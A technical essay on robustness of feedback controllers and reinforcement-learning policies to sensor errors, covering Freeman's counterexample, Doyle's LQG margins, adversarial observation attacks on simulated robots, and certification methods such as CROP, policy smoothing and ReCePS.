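In 1995 the control theorist Randy Freeman published a plant with two state variables that an ordinary continuous feedback stabilises when the readings are exact. He proved that no continuous feedback acting only on the current reading can make it ISS with respect to sensor errors. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, simplify the plant with a change of coordinates. The sensor reports a vector x. Rotate that vector about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its squared length, and call the result η. The plant then obeys

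η̇₁ = −η₁,  η̇₂ = (η₁² + η₂²)·η₂ + u.

The first coordinate decays to zero without control. The second grows at an increasing rate unless u counteracts it. With exact readings, the controller u = −(η₁² + η₂²)·η₂ − η₂ gives η̇₂ = −η₂. If the actuator error is at most W, the same controller keeps η₂ within W of zero in the long run.

Sensor errors are much more dangerous because the rotation angle depends on squared distance. At a distance of 10 from the origin, moving the reading outward by 0.16 increases the squared distance by about π, which turns η through half a circle. At a distance of 100, an error of 0.016 has the same effect.

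Suppose the true state is η = (0, 10) and an attacker shifts the reading outward by 0.16. The controller computes η = (0, −10.16). Any feedback that stabilises the plant with exact readings must push upward there by more than 10.16³, because otherwise η₂ would never return to zero. The true η₂ is positive, so the push adds to its growth. If the attacker keeps adjusting the error as the state moves, the state reaches infinity in less than 1/400 of a unit of time. A smaller limit on the error doesn't prevent this, since the attack still works when the plant starts far enough out.

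### Controllers with a clock or a memory

Freeman's proof does not rule out controllers that use more than the current reading. Nešić and Sontag (1998), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with positive outputs*, report that Freeman later achieved ISS on his plant with a time-varying controller. In their view, linear plants whose sensor measures only a magnitude capture some of the most important features of the counterexample. Likewise, when Freeman's plant is far from the origin and sensor errors are small, the controller can determine the size of the state but not which way to push.

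Their own controller cycles through four modes, each lasting as many samples as the plant has state variables. For the scalar plant, whose state grows by a fifth per step, a cycle takes four steps. Suppose the state is −8 and the sensor reports its magnitude without error.

1. The controller applies no control and reads 8. With a 25 percent safety margin, it concludes that the state was within 10 of the target, on one side or the other.
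2. The state has drifted to −9.6. The controller pushes by +24.4, enough to reach the positive side from anywhere in that range, and the state jumps to 12.9.
3. The controller applies no control and reads 12.9. It now knows the sign as well as the size. Meanwhile the state grows to 15.5.
4. The controller pushes by −18.5, and the state lands on zero.

Nešić and Sontag prove that with sensor errors of at most ε, the state ends up no farther from the target than a constant multiple of ε. For the scalar plant with this safety margin, an attacker can push the state to about 14.5ε, compared with 1.4ε when the original controller is used with a sensor that reports the sign. Even without errors, the controller has to move the state almost twice as far from the target before bringing it back.

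Sanfelice and Teel's hybrid controller, which combines continuous action with discrete switches, finds the right direction by trial and error. It bases the size of its push on the size of the reading, which a sensor error changes only slightly. The sign of the push is +1 or −1. If the sign is wrong, the state grows, and the controller reverses the sign when the tracked size has doubled since the last update. A timer prevents endlessly rapid switching. The controller achieves practical ISS, meaning that the usual bound holds apart from a remainder that the designer can make as small as desired. The designer does not need to know a limit on the noise in advance.

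The control input has to be large enough to recover from a wrong guess. For Freeman's plant, Sanfelice and Teel use an input of about 181 times the cube of the measured distance. At a distance of 2, this is about 1,450, while the controller for exact readings needs at most 10. They present their design as the first of its type for this plant, although Nešić and Sontag had already credited Freeman's time-varying controller with full ISS.

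### Guarantees for small errors

A weaker guarantee is much easier to obtain. If the plant and the feedback are both continuous, for any bounded set of starting states there is some noise level below which the state stays bounded. This level may shrink as the set grows. In Freeman's plant, the noise must be below 0.16 for a set that extends to distance 10, and below 0.016 for one that extends to 100.

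Some plants cannot be stabilised by any continuous feedback, and for these, even tiny sensor errors can matter. Sontag describes a plant whose state can move only along circles through the target. The natural controller moves the state clockwise if it is to the right of the top of the circle, opposite the target, and counterclockwise if it is to the left. If a small sensor error always makes the state appear to be on the wrong side of the top, the controller keeps pushing it back there and the state never reaches the target. The controller can avoid this by choosing a direction and holding it for a minimum time, until the state is too far from the top for the error to matter.

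Sontag (1999), in *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors*, proves that if any controller can stabilise a plant, then one that samples slowly enough can bring the state from any bounded region to near the target despite small measurement errors. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, extend the result to actuator errors, with no fixed limit on their size. Their controller must sample often enough to steer the plant, but the sensor error must also stay below a constant times the shortest interval between samples. Halving that interval halves the sensor error the proof allows, so an engineer who samples faster to improve control could lose the guarantee.

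Later designs often assume tolerance of sensor errors. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems With Limited Information Feedback* (Liberzon and Hespanha, 2005) shows how to stabilise a plant from coarsely encoded samples of its state, given a feedback law that is ISS with respect to measurement errors. No continuous memoryless law meets that condition for Freeman's plant.

### Fading disturbances and steep dynamics

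Fast recovery from every starting state does not ensure ISS either. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, construct systems that are globally exponentially stable (GES), meaning that every deviation shrinks at least as fast as a fixed exponential. Their discrete-time version is

x₁(t+1) = h(x₁(t)·x₂(t))·x₁(t),  x₂(t+1) = d(t),

where h is a continuous function with values between −2 and 2, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. Without a disturbance, both states are zero after two steps.

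Suppose the system instead starts at x₁ = 1000 and x₂ = 0.001, with a disturbance that starts at 0.0005 and halves at each step. The product of the two states stays at 1, so h stays at 2 and x₁ doubles at every step. After ten steps x₁ has passed one million, while the disturbances add up to less than 0.001. With a larger initial x₁, even smaller disturbances are enough.

Teel and Hespanha's disturbance acts on the plant directly, but a sensor error can have the same effect. Suppose the plant's second equation is x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t), and the controller tries to cancel x₂ using a sensor that reads x₂ + d. It applies u = −(x₂ + d), which makes the next value of x₂ equal to −d, so an attacker who chooses the readings can produce the same runaway.

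The weakness in this system is that a tiny change in the current state can greatly change the next one. The points (1000, 0) and (1000, 0.001) are only 0.001 apart, but their next states are 2,000 apart. Exponential stability does give a bound if the closed-loop equations have a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Teel and Hespanha cite the standard result that such a loop has a Lyapunov function that falls in proportion to |x|², while a disturbance d raises it by at most a term proportional to |x|·|d|, plus a term proportional to |d|² in discrete time. The function therefore still decreases when |x| is large compared with |d|.

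If the controller and the plant's response to it also have finite Lipschitz constants, a sensor error acts as a disturbance of proportional size, and the loop is ISS for errors of any size. A stable loop with a linear plant and a linear controller always meets these conditions. A nonlinear plant can meet them too, but the engineer needs a model good enough to prove exponential stability everywhere. Freeman's plant and the plant with x(t)² both fail because their equations become steeper with distance from the origin. For the plant with x(t)², the proof of boundedness covers only errors below 0.25.

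## Why reward-trained neural policies carry no such bound

The methods so far start from a bound that the designer wants and produce a controller that meets it. Reinforcement learning instead optimises an average reward, and control engineers were optimising averages with LQG control long before neural policies existed. If the controller measures the whole state exactly, the optimal loop provably tolerates large errors in actuator strength. It was an open question whether any such guarantee holds when the controller must estimate the state from a noisy sensor. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that none does.

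### Doyle's example

The plant has two states and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,  ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w,  y = x₁ + v,

where w and v are random noise. The cost is the long-run average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects both estimated states by g times the innovation, which is the gap between the reading and the model's prediction of it. It then applies u = −f times the sum of the two estimates. The optimal gains are

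f = 2 + √(4 + q),  g = 2 + √(4 + s),

where s is the intensity of w, and v has intensity 1.

Now suppose the actuator delivers m·u instead of u, and the controller's model still assumes m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

1 − (f + g − 4)/(2fg) < m < 1 + 1/(fg).

A large q penalises deviations heavily, and a large s makes the plant noisy. Both raise the gains, and the permitted range of m around 1 shrinks towards zero. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the example with f and g both equal to 10,000, and an actuator one part in a million too strong destabilises the loop. With exact readings of both states, the same f keeps the loop stable for every m from 0.0004 upwards.

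The example concerns the actuator, but the loop is equally sensitive to sensor errors. In a linear loop with one sensor and one actuator, a sensor that reads everything 1 percent too high affects stability exactly as an actuator that pushes 1 percent too hard. If the sensor instead always reads ε too high, the state comes to rest at x₁ = f·g·ε. With q = s = 1,000, both gains are about 34, so the state rests about 1,135ε from its target. The loop is stable and a finite bound exists, but the bound is too large to be useful. The average cost barely reflects this problem because it assumes random sensor noise.

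### Policy search on the same plant

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) turned Doyle's plant into a reinforcement-learning problem, with q = s = 1,000, a time step of 0.1 seconds and the negative LQG cost as the reward. The policy was a linear controller with four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the plant. Gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points found a policy whose cost was 8.3 percent above the optimum. It tolerates an actuator gain between 0.9633 and 1.0109, compared with 0.9802 to 1.0007 for the optimal controller. Being suboptimal made the learned policy slightly more tolerant, but a 1.1 percent increase in gain still destabilises it. By the small-gain theorem, its closed-loop gain from sensor error to x₁ must be at least 1/0.0109, or about 90.

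Venkataraman and Seiler computed the gradients exactly from the plant equations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates them from trial runs. The thin margins therefore resulted from optimizing the reward, not from a shortage of data.

On this plant, adding more process noise during training makes the optimal controller's margins smaller. Noise enters the loop from outside, whereas an error in the actuator's strength multiplies a signal already in the loop. Venkataraman and Seiler improved the margins by multiplying the control action in training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. They tried values of b up to 0.4, and both the margins and the control cost rose with b. The same method worked on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. The policy still learns to do well on average across the sampled factors. Venkataraman and Seiler used the plant's equations to compute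 the margins of their first learned policy, but they note that the margins can also be estimated from data alone.

Maximizing expected reward does not guarantee a worst-case bound, so the bound has to come from a different objective or a separate proof. For linear plants, the first approach has solid theoretical support. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) presents a model-free policy-gradient method that provably solves H-infinity-type disturbance-attenuation problems from a finite number of samples. The hard part of the proof is showing that the iterates stay within the set of controllers that meet the bound, because a gradient step can improve the objective and still move the controller out of that set.

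### What else a proof would need

Besides lacking the right objective, a deep neural policy lacks the plant equations that every calculation in the earlier sections used. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) notes that stability margins are easy to compute for a linear system, difficult for a nonlinear model and impossible to compute analytically without a model. It estimates them by experiment instead, which measures the margins of one plant at the time of the test. A policy trained in a simulator does have a model of sorts, but the simulator is a program that returns the next state, and it rarely comes with a stated limit on how far it differs from the real plant.

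The policy is also too nonlinear for the linear theory, since it reacts differently to the same sensor error in different states. For nonlinear plants and controllers, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation over the whole state space, replaces the two Riccati equations of H-infinity control. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, call this equation "extremely difficult to solve directly".

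Training reward also doesn't constrain how a policy responds to readings it never met in training. Suppose a policy for the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) is trained with exact readings and starting deviations of at most 10. It learns u = −0.7·y for readings up to 10 in size, and u = 0 beyond that. No reading in training exceeds 10, so this policy earns the same reward as the linear controller. If the sensor then reads 2 too high, the linear controller keeps the state within 2.8 of its target in the long run. With the learned policy, a true deviation of 9 produces a reading of 11 and no control action, so the next deviation is 10.8. The deviation then grows by 20% at every step, even if the sensor recovers immediately.

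A real network wouldn't switch off so neatly. Its output outside the training data depends on its architecture and on chance details of training, and the reward doesn't limit it.

### When the policy sees a false state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of each next state. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of readings that an adversary may substitute for the true state s, for instance every reading within ε of s in each component. At each step the adversary picks a reading from B(s), the policy chooses its action from that reading, and the plant's next state depends on that action and the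 true state s.

Finding the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem with the sign of the reward reversed. The policy's worst-case reward is therefore well defined and, in small problems, computable. Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an adversary, this may not be true of any stationary policy, which applies one fixed rule to the current reading.

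Their proof uses three states, but two are enough to see why. A valve must open if a tank is high and close if it is low. The policy makes one decision and scores 1 if it is right, and the adversary can report either level as the other. A policy that trusts the reading is then always wrong. One that always opens the valve is right only when the tank is high. One that always closes it is right only when the tank is low. Tossing a coin is right half the time in both states, and no deterministic policy does that well in both. No policy is best from both states, so the designer must decide how much each state matters.

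Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage. For a policy with discount factor ρ, the strongest adversary lowers the expected discounted reward by at most

2·(1 + ρ/(1−ρ)²)·R·D,

where R is the largest reward per step in absolute value. D measures how far a permitted false reading can shift the policy's probabilities over actions, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With ρ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800·R. The total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so the inequality says something new only if D is below about 1 percent. Its main use has been as a recipe for training, in which a penalty on D is subtracted from the reward. The bound also concerns reward alone and puts no limit on the plant's state.

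### Attacks and the defences against them

The scores from the 2020 experiments are now dated, but they clearly show the gap between random errors and errors chosen by an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train policies that make simulated robots walk. For the humanoid robot, they limited the error in each normalised reading to 0.075. The ordinary humanoid policy scored 5,271 without errors, 5,648 with random errors and 884 under the strongest attack. That attack combined a search for the reading that changes the action most with a search guided by a learned estimate of future reward. On the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the score of a different kind of policy from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

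Training on attacked readings, the standard defence for image classifiers, worked badly. A one-legged hopping robot trained with half its steps under attack scored 174 without any attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. The penalty on D worked far better, and the humanoid trained with it scored 6,074 under attack.

In 2021, Zhang's group proposed training the attacker by reinforcement learning, so that it plans over a whole episode, and training policy and attacker in turns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new defences against such learned attackers. On the two-legged walking robot Walker2d, a PPO policy trained with the 2020 penalty scored above 3,900 under six of eight attacks but below 300 under the other two. Those two used the same attack methods as two of the six, and differed only in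 training the attacker with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO. An evaluator who trained attackers only with PPO would therefore have reported a robust policy.

The 2025 paper's defence, VALT, does not train a separate attacker. The attacker's gain is the policy's loss, so the estimate of future reward that the policy already learns also identifies the most harmful readings. VALT therefore needs between a twentieth and a sixth as many simulated steps as training the policy and attacker in turns with PPO. It has two variants, and the table uses the one with the higher worst score on each robot.

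| Simulated robot | SAC, no attack | SAC, worst attack | VALT, no attack | VALT, worst attack | Best worst-attack score of any method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 4,647 (VALT) |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3,297 | 3,212 | 3,212 (VALT) |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 337 | 5,604 | 4,981 | 5,180 (2020 penalty with SAC) |
| Ant | 6,583 | −1,953 | 6,719 | 2,757 | 3,196 (2020 penalty with PPO) |

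VALT lowers the undisturbed reward by 45 percent on HalfCheetah but does not lower it on Ant. On Hopper, ordinary SAC already resists attack, so the defences account for little of the robustness there. The penalty from 2020 still has the highest worst-case score on two of the four robots, so progress since then has been uneven.

Each "worst" score is also an average over twenty episodes, reported for the median of several training runs. On Ant, the VALT score of 2,757 has a standard deviation of 1,297, so some episodes scored much lower. A stronger ninth attack could lower any score in the table. None of these scores bounds the robot's position or speed.

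### Policies trained against an opponent

Some learned policies withstand disturbances better than conventional controllers in tests. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a policy called RLAC to balance a pole on a simulated cart while a second network learned to push the cart at the worst moments. They compared it with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the counterpart of LQG for exact state readings, and with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a plant model to re-plan its actions at every step. Both conventional controllers were given the full model. The pole fell least often under RLAC, which could also recover from sudden forces four to six times the largest control input. The other methods almost always failed under those forces.

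RLAC also coped well with changes to the plant. It was trained with a pole length of 0.5 and a cart mass of 1, in the simulator's units. Han and colleagues then varied the length from 0.2 to 2.0 and the mass from 0.4 to 2.0, and under RLAC the pole never fell for most combinations. LQR did well near the original values and worse away from them, though it beat the learned policies when the pole was short and the cart light. RLAC's advantage is probably due partly to the plant, because LQR uses a linear approximation around upright that no longer holds when a hard shove tips the pole too far. The tests covered pushes and altered parts, but not false sensor readings.

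Lee and Lee (2025) apply a similar idea to a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor following a path in random wind, training it against an opponent that applies forces to the aircraft. In the strongest wind, up to 20 m/s, their policy stayed about 0.22 m from its moving target on average, compared with about 0.36 m for the next best method. In the lightest wind it was slightly worse than that method, at 0.17 m against 0.13 m. They compared their policy with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, but not with LQR or MPC. They trained those four only in winds up to 5 m/s because training them under stronger disturbances did not produce reasonable policies. Here too, the disturbance acts on the plant and the sensors are exact.

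Both methods borrow the two-player game from H-infinity control, but not its guarantee. Under the H-infinity bound, the cost is at most η² times the disturbance energy for every disturbance. Lee and Lee derive the same inequality only for the disturbance that their trained opponent produces. If that opponent is weak or has settled on a poor strategy, the inequality can hold for its disturbance while a different one violates it. In the scalar loop, an opponent that had learned to flip the sign of the sensor error at every step would record a gain of 0.47, although the true gain is 1.4.

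RLAC comes closer to a proof. Han and colleagues state a theorem that gives an energy-gain bound if a Lyapunov function satisfies a certain inequality. The inequality is averaged over the states that the loop visits, so it can hold overall while failing badly in rare states. Training penalizes violations of the inequality, estimated from sampled transitions. A small penalty at the end of training is encouraging, but the theorem requires the inequality to hold for all starting distributions and disturbances within stated limits, which no finite set of samples covers. The trained policy may well satisfy the bound, but establishing that would take a further proof about the finished network.

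Lee and Lee also report an "average H-infinity norm" for each controller, calculated as the ratio of cost to squared disturbance under random wind. For their policy on the first test path, this ratio is 247 when the wind stays below 5 m/s and 59 when it reaches 15 m/s. The H-infinity norm of a closed loop is a maximum over all disturbances, so it can't depend on how hard the wind blew during the test.

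## Certified bounds for policies under bounded observation noise

Certification methods analyze a finished neural policy, regardless of how it was trained. Since 2019, researchers have certified the network's estimate of future reward at a state, the action it chooses there, and the total reward of an episode. Each certificate holds for sensor errors up to a stated size, but only a bound on total reward applies to the outcome of the whole episode.

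### Value estimates and actions at a single state

Most of this work concerns deep Q-networks, which suit tasks with few possible actions. Given a sensor reading, the network estimates the total future reward that would follow each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

In 2019 Lütjens, Everett and How proposed a more cautious rule, called CARRL. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) describe it in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, CARRL passes the whole range of states within ε of the reading through the network layer by layer to get a guaranteed minimum for each action's estimate, then picks the action with the highest minimum. Suppose the estimate for opening a valve is 10 at the reading but could be as low as 3 for some state within ε, while the estimate for leaving it shut is 8 at the reading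 and at least 6 across that range. An ordinary Q-network would open the valve, but CARRL would leave it shut.

The value CARRL certifies is still the network's estimate. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL guarantees the stability of this estimate but does not bound the reward the policy actually earns. If the network overestimates an action's value, the guaranteed minimum for that action may also be too high.

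Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify the action. They add Gaussian noise to the reading many times, average the network's estimates over the noisy copies, and let the policy choose by these averages. The chosen action then stays the same for every error smaller than the certified radius

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)], with q = (Q − V_min)/(V_max − V_min).

- σ is the width (standard deviation) of the added noise.
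- Q is an averaged estimate. The best action has Q₁ and the second-best has Q₂.
- V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest estimates allowed, so q₁ and q₂ lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm clips any output outside this range.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.1 × (0.84 − 0.25), or about 0.059. The formula works because averaging over noise limits how steeply the estimates can change. An error of size r changes σ·Φ⁻¹(q) by at most r. This value can fall by r for the best action and rise by r for the runner-up, so their order cannot flip until r reaches half the gap between them. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings the two actions' estimates closer together, so the best σ depends on the task.

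The size of the error here is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all components of the reading. An error of 0.059 spread evenly over an 84 × 84 pixel image is 0.0007 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is less than a fifth of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

Wu and colleagues applied the certificate to nine training methods. On the Atari game Freeway, RadialRL, which trains against worst-case errors, had the largest radius at every noise width up to 1.0. Wider noise barely increased the radius for ordinary training, training with added noise or training on attacked readings. On Pong, a version of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 penalty had the largest radius, and most of the methods worked well only at noise widths of about 0.01 to 0.03. The radius also rose and fell periodically during play, so an attacker who picks the right moment needs a much smaller error.

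This certificate requires discrete actions. A continuous action, such as a torque, usually shifts slightly with any change in the sensor reading, so the comparable guarantee is a bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant. Certifying the actions does not by itself show that the plant stays stable.

### From certified actions to a certified reward

If a policy's action is certified at every step of an episode and the plant is deterministic, an attack leaves the total reward unchanged. This guarantee fails if even one step is uncertified, because a different action at that step can lead to states the certificates don't cover.

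Wu and colleagues use a search to bound the total reward. At each state they compute one radius for the second-best action, a larger one for the third-best, and so on. For a given error size, these radii show which actions an attacker might cause. The algorithm tries each one in the simulator, continues from the resulting states, and reports the lowest total reward it finds. On Freeway, the certified reward of some methods equalled their reward under a real attack over a wide range of error sizes, so no better bound was possible there. On Pong, the search gave a nonzero bound only for small errors and narrow noise.

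The search can become enormous, with about 3.5 billion possible sequences if an attacker can cause any of three actions at each of 20 steps. The result also covers only one starting state. Each check on a sampled average can be wrong, and with a failure chance of 0.001 per check and 500 attackable states, confidence in the whole certificate falls to about 61 percent.

### Randomized smoothing of a whole episode

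Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, allows individual actions to change and bounds the total reward directly. It adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying image classifiers, and has four steps.

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of width σ to every reading before it reaches the policy, both in training and in use.
2. Choose a threshold for the total reward and run many episodes without an attack. Count how often the reward passes the threshold and subtract a margin for sampling error. The result, p, is a lower bound on the probability of passing.
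3. Give the attacker a budget B for the whole episode, where B² is the sum of the squares of all the errors. Under any attack within this budget, the probability of passing is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).
4. To bound the average reward, repeat step 3 for many thresholds and combine the results.

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p = 0.99 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2, and an attack has total size at most B = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, subtracting B/σ = 1 leaves 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91. The attack therefore lowers the success rate by at most about 8 percentage points, even if it would have ruined an undefended policy. The loss is small because the policy already succeeds on readings with this much noise, and the attack mostly produces readings that the noise could have produced by itself.

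The number of test episodes limits the certificate. Even if all 10,000 episodes pass, p is only 0.9997 at 95 percent confidence, and the bound falls to one half when B reaches 3.4σ.

### Attackers who adapt during the episode

For image classifiers, the proof assumes that the attacker chooses an error without knowing the noise. The noisy inputs then follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution with or without an attack, and the attack only shifts the mean. The proof compares the two distributions.

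In an episode, the attacker acts again after every step and can learn from the policy's actions. For example, a valve opening after the first reading might be a sign that suggests the first noise value was positive. The attacker can then push the second reading up after positive noise and down after negative noise. Over both steps, half of the cloud of noisy readings moves one way and half the other. The attacked cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the classifier proof fails.

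Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in stages. They first show that an attacker gains nothing from random choices, because some fixed rule always does at least as much damage. Under such a rule, the earlier history determines the last error, so the remaining noise is again a shifted isotropic Gaussian, and the worst case depends only on the length of the shift. The proof can therefore merge the last error into the one before it, keeping the sum of squares the same, without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this back to the start leaves one error of size B in a single component of the first reading.

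The original argument works against that single error. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the event of probability p that becomes least likely when one distribution replaces another. When the two distributions are Gaussians that differ only by a shift, this event is the noisy reading falling on one side of a flat boundary, and its probability under attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Some games reach this bound exactly. Kumar and colleagues construct a single-step game in which the policy wins only if the first component of the noisy reading is below a cutoff. Any better bound would require assumptions about the plant or the policy.

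Wu and colleagues also certify total reward by adding noise to whole episodes, but their proof lacks the adaptive step, and they state that it doesn't apply to adaptive attackers. One version of their bound subtracts about 0.8·B/σ times the range of possible rewards. In the example above, it would reduce 0.99 to 0.19 instead of 0.91. They call this version "too loose to have any practical usage". The other version bounds a percentile of the reward, such as the median, and is much tighter.

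### How steady sensor errors use up the budget

The budget B measures the attack by its energy, as the H-infinity norm does, so a persistent error exhausts it. A constant error of 0.02 in one sensor uses 0.02·√T over T steps. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the bound falls as follows:

| Steps in the episode | Budget used, B | Guaranteed probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
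| 480 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 900 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

The Darmstadt heating controller takes 480 steps a day, so an error of this size would reduce the certificate's probability guarantee to about 50% after one day, even if the error did not harm the plant.

In the scalar loop, the 1.4ε bound guarantees that the state stays within 0.028 of its target, no matter how long the loop runs. The smoothing theorem uses no information about the plant, so it must also hold for a plant in which one early error ruins every later reward.

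Wu and colleagues' percentile bound has the same √T term. With 100 steps and the same numbers, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without attack. With 2,500 steps, it is at least the 0.00003rd percentile. Estimating that percentile at 95 percent confidence would take about ten million episodes.

Wider noise slows the bound's decline but worsens performance. Keeping the bound at 0.91 over 2,500 steps requires σ = 1.0, which is 50 times the sensor error. Even with a perfect sensor, noise of width σ makes the state of the scalar loop vary by about 0.81σ (root-mean-square). At σ = 0.2 this is 0.16, nearly six times the largest deviation that sensor errors could cause. Smoothing would therefore be a poor choice for that loop. It makes more sense for a neural policy that can fail under small errors and for which no closed-loop gain is available.

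### Policy smoothing in experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks, computing each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95 percent confidence. Two of the tasks are Atari games played from 84 × 84 images. The version of Pong used ends at the first goal, typically after about 100 steps, and Freeway runs for 250 steps. The other two are Cartpole, which lasts up to 200 steps, and Mountain Car, in which a car has 999 steps to climb out of a valley. Only Mountain Car has a continuous action, the car's acceleration.

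On one-goal Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed policy's certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack. This is a strong result because it compares the smoothed policy's worst case with the undefended policy's reward under a single attack, which may not be the strongest possible. Kumar and colleagues don't claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car. Smoothed policies also earned much more reward under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The bounds may be conservative, or the attacks may have been weak, since a policy that adds its own random noise is difficult to attack.

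On a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals, the method's bound was too low to show any benefit from smoothing. Each round depends only loosely on the one before, so a single error can affect few of the later points. To spoil every round, an attacker needs a noise budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound doesn't reflect this, because the theorem allows for one error damaging all later rewards.

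All these certificates depend on p, which comes from simulated episodes. Running 10,000 episodes of one-goal Pong takes a little over an hour at the reported speed. Running as many day-long episodes on a real heating network would take 27 years, so p would have to be measured in simulation and the certificate would apply to the simulator.

### Tighter bounds and risk-averse training

Policy smoothing sets thresholds across the range of rewards and bounds the probability of passing each one. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds the average reward in a single calculation. It finds the lowest average reward among all probability distributions over episodes that are close enough to the unattacked one. Closeness is measured by an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. This turns the search into a convex optimisation problem with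 two unknowns. The method uses 1,000 episodes to choose the unknowns and another 10,000 to compute the bound at 99 percent confidence.

ReCePS gave higher certified rewards than policy smoothing, most clearly on Freeway with large budgets, but the advantage shrank as the noise grew wider. On Cartpole, ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget and policy smoothing took 0.039. On Freeway, they took about the same time. However, in a one-step game where reward falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises, policy smoothing's bound is exact at every threshold at once. With unlimited episodes, no valid bound that uses only the scores could be higher, so any real advantage must come from how the two methods handle a finite sample.

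Mu and colleagues also certify policies against an attacker who can change a limited number of actions, and against budgets that add up absolute errors instead of squares. A steady error of 0.02 uses 2.0 of the absolute-error budget in 100 steps, compared with 0.2 when the budget limits the square root of the summed squares.

Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to risk-averse goals. They replace the average reward with

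(1/β)·log E[exp(β·R)],

where R is the total reward and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a policy with unpredictable rewards scores lower. They train policies with different values of β and then compute certificates for each, including the ordinary certificate for average reward.

On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the certified bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The bounds also rose and then fell on Cartpole and a machine-maintenance problem. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average.

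The smoothing formula suggests a reason. Suppose one policy scores 90 in every episode, and another scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 90. Under an attack with B = σ, and ignoring sampling error, the first policy's certified average remains 90. The second's falls to 61, because the attack can raise its failure rate from 10% to 39%. Risk-averse training favours the first policy. Avoiding rare failures matters more as the budget grows. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a width of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. A budget of 0.2 is enough to reduce a passing probability of 0.99 to 0.05. Beyond that, the certificate depends almost entirely on the policy's worst episodes.

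The maintenance problem shows why too much caution raises costs. A machine wears from state 0 towards 10, maintenance costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy uses a lower threshold, so at high wear a false reading is less likely to change its decision. An extremely risk-averse policy repeatedly incurs the maintenance cost by repairing a machine that is nearly new.

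Li and colleagues assume that the attacker corrupts only the first reading. The adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues justifies this for budgets based on squares or absolute values, which Li and colleagues use in all their experiments. Their theory also allows budgets based on higher powers, and there the assumption can fail because an error spread over many steps uses little of the budget. With fourth powers, a steady error of 0.02 over 2,500 steps uses a budget of only 0.14. When σ = 0.2, a single error of 0.14 lowers a passing probability of 0.99 to about 0.95, but the steady error could lower it to 0.004, and a data sheet that limits only the peak error allows the steady one.

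## Why certified actions do not add up to a stable loop

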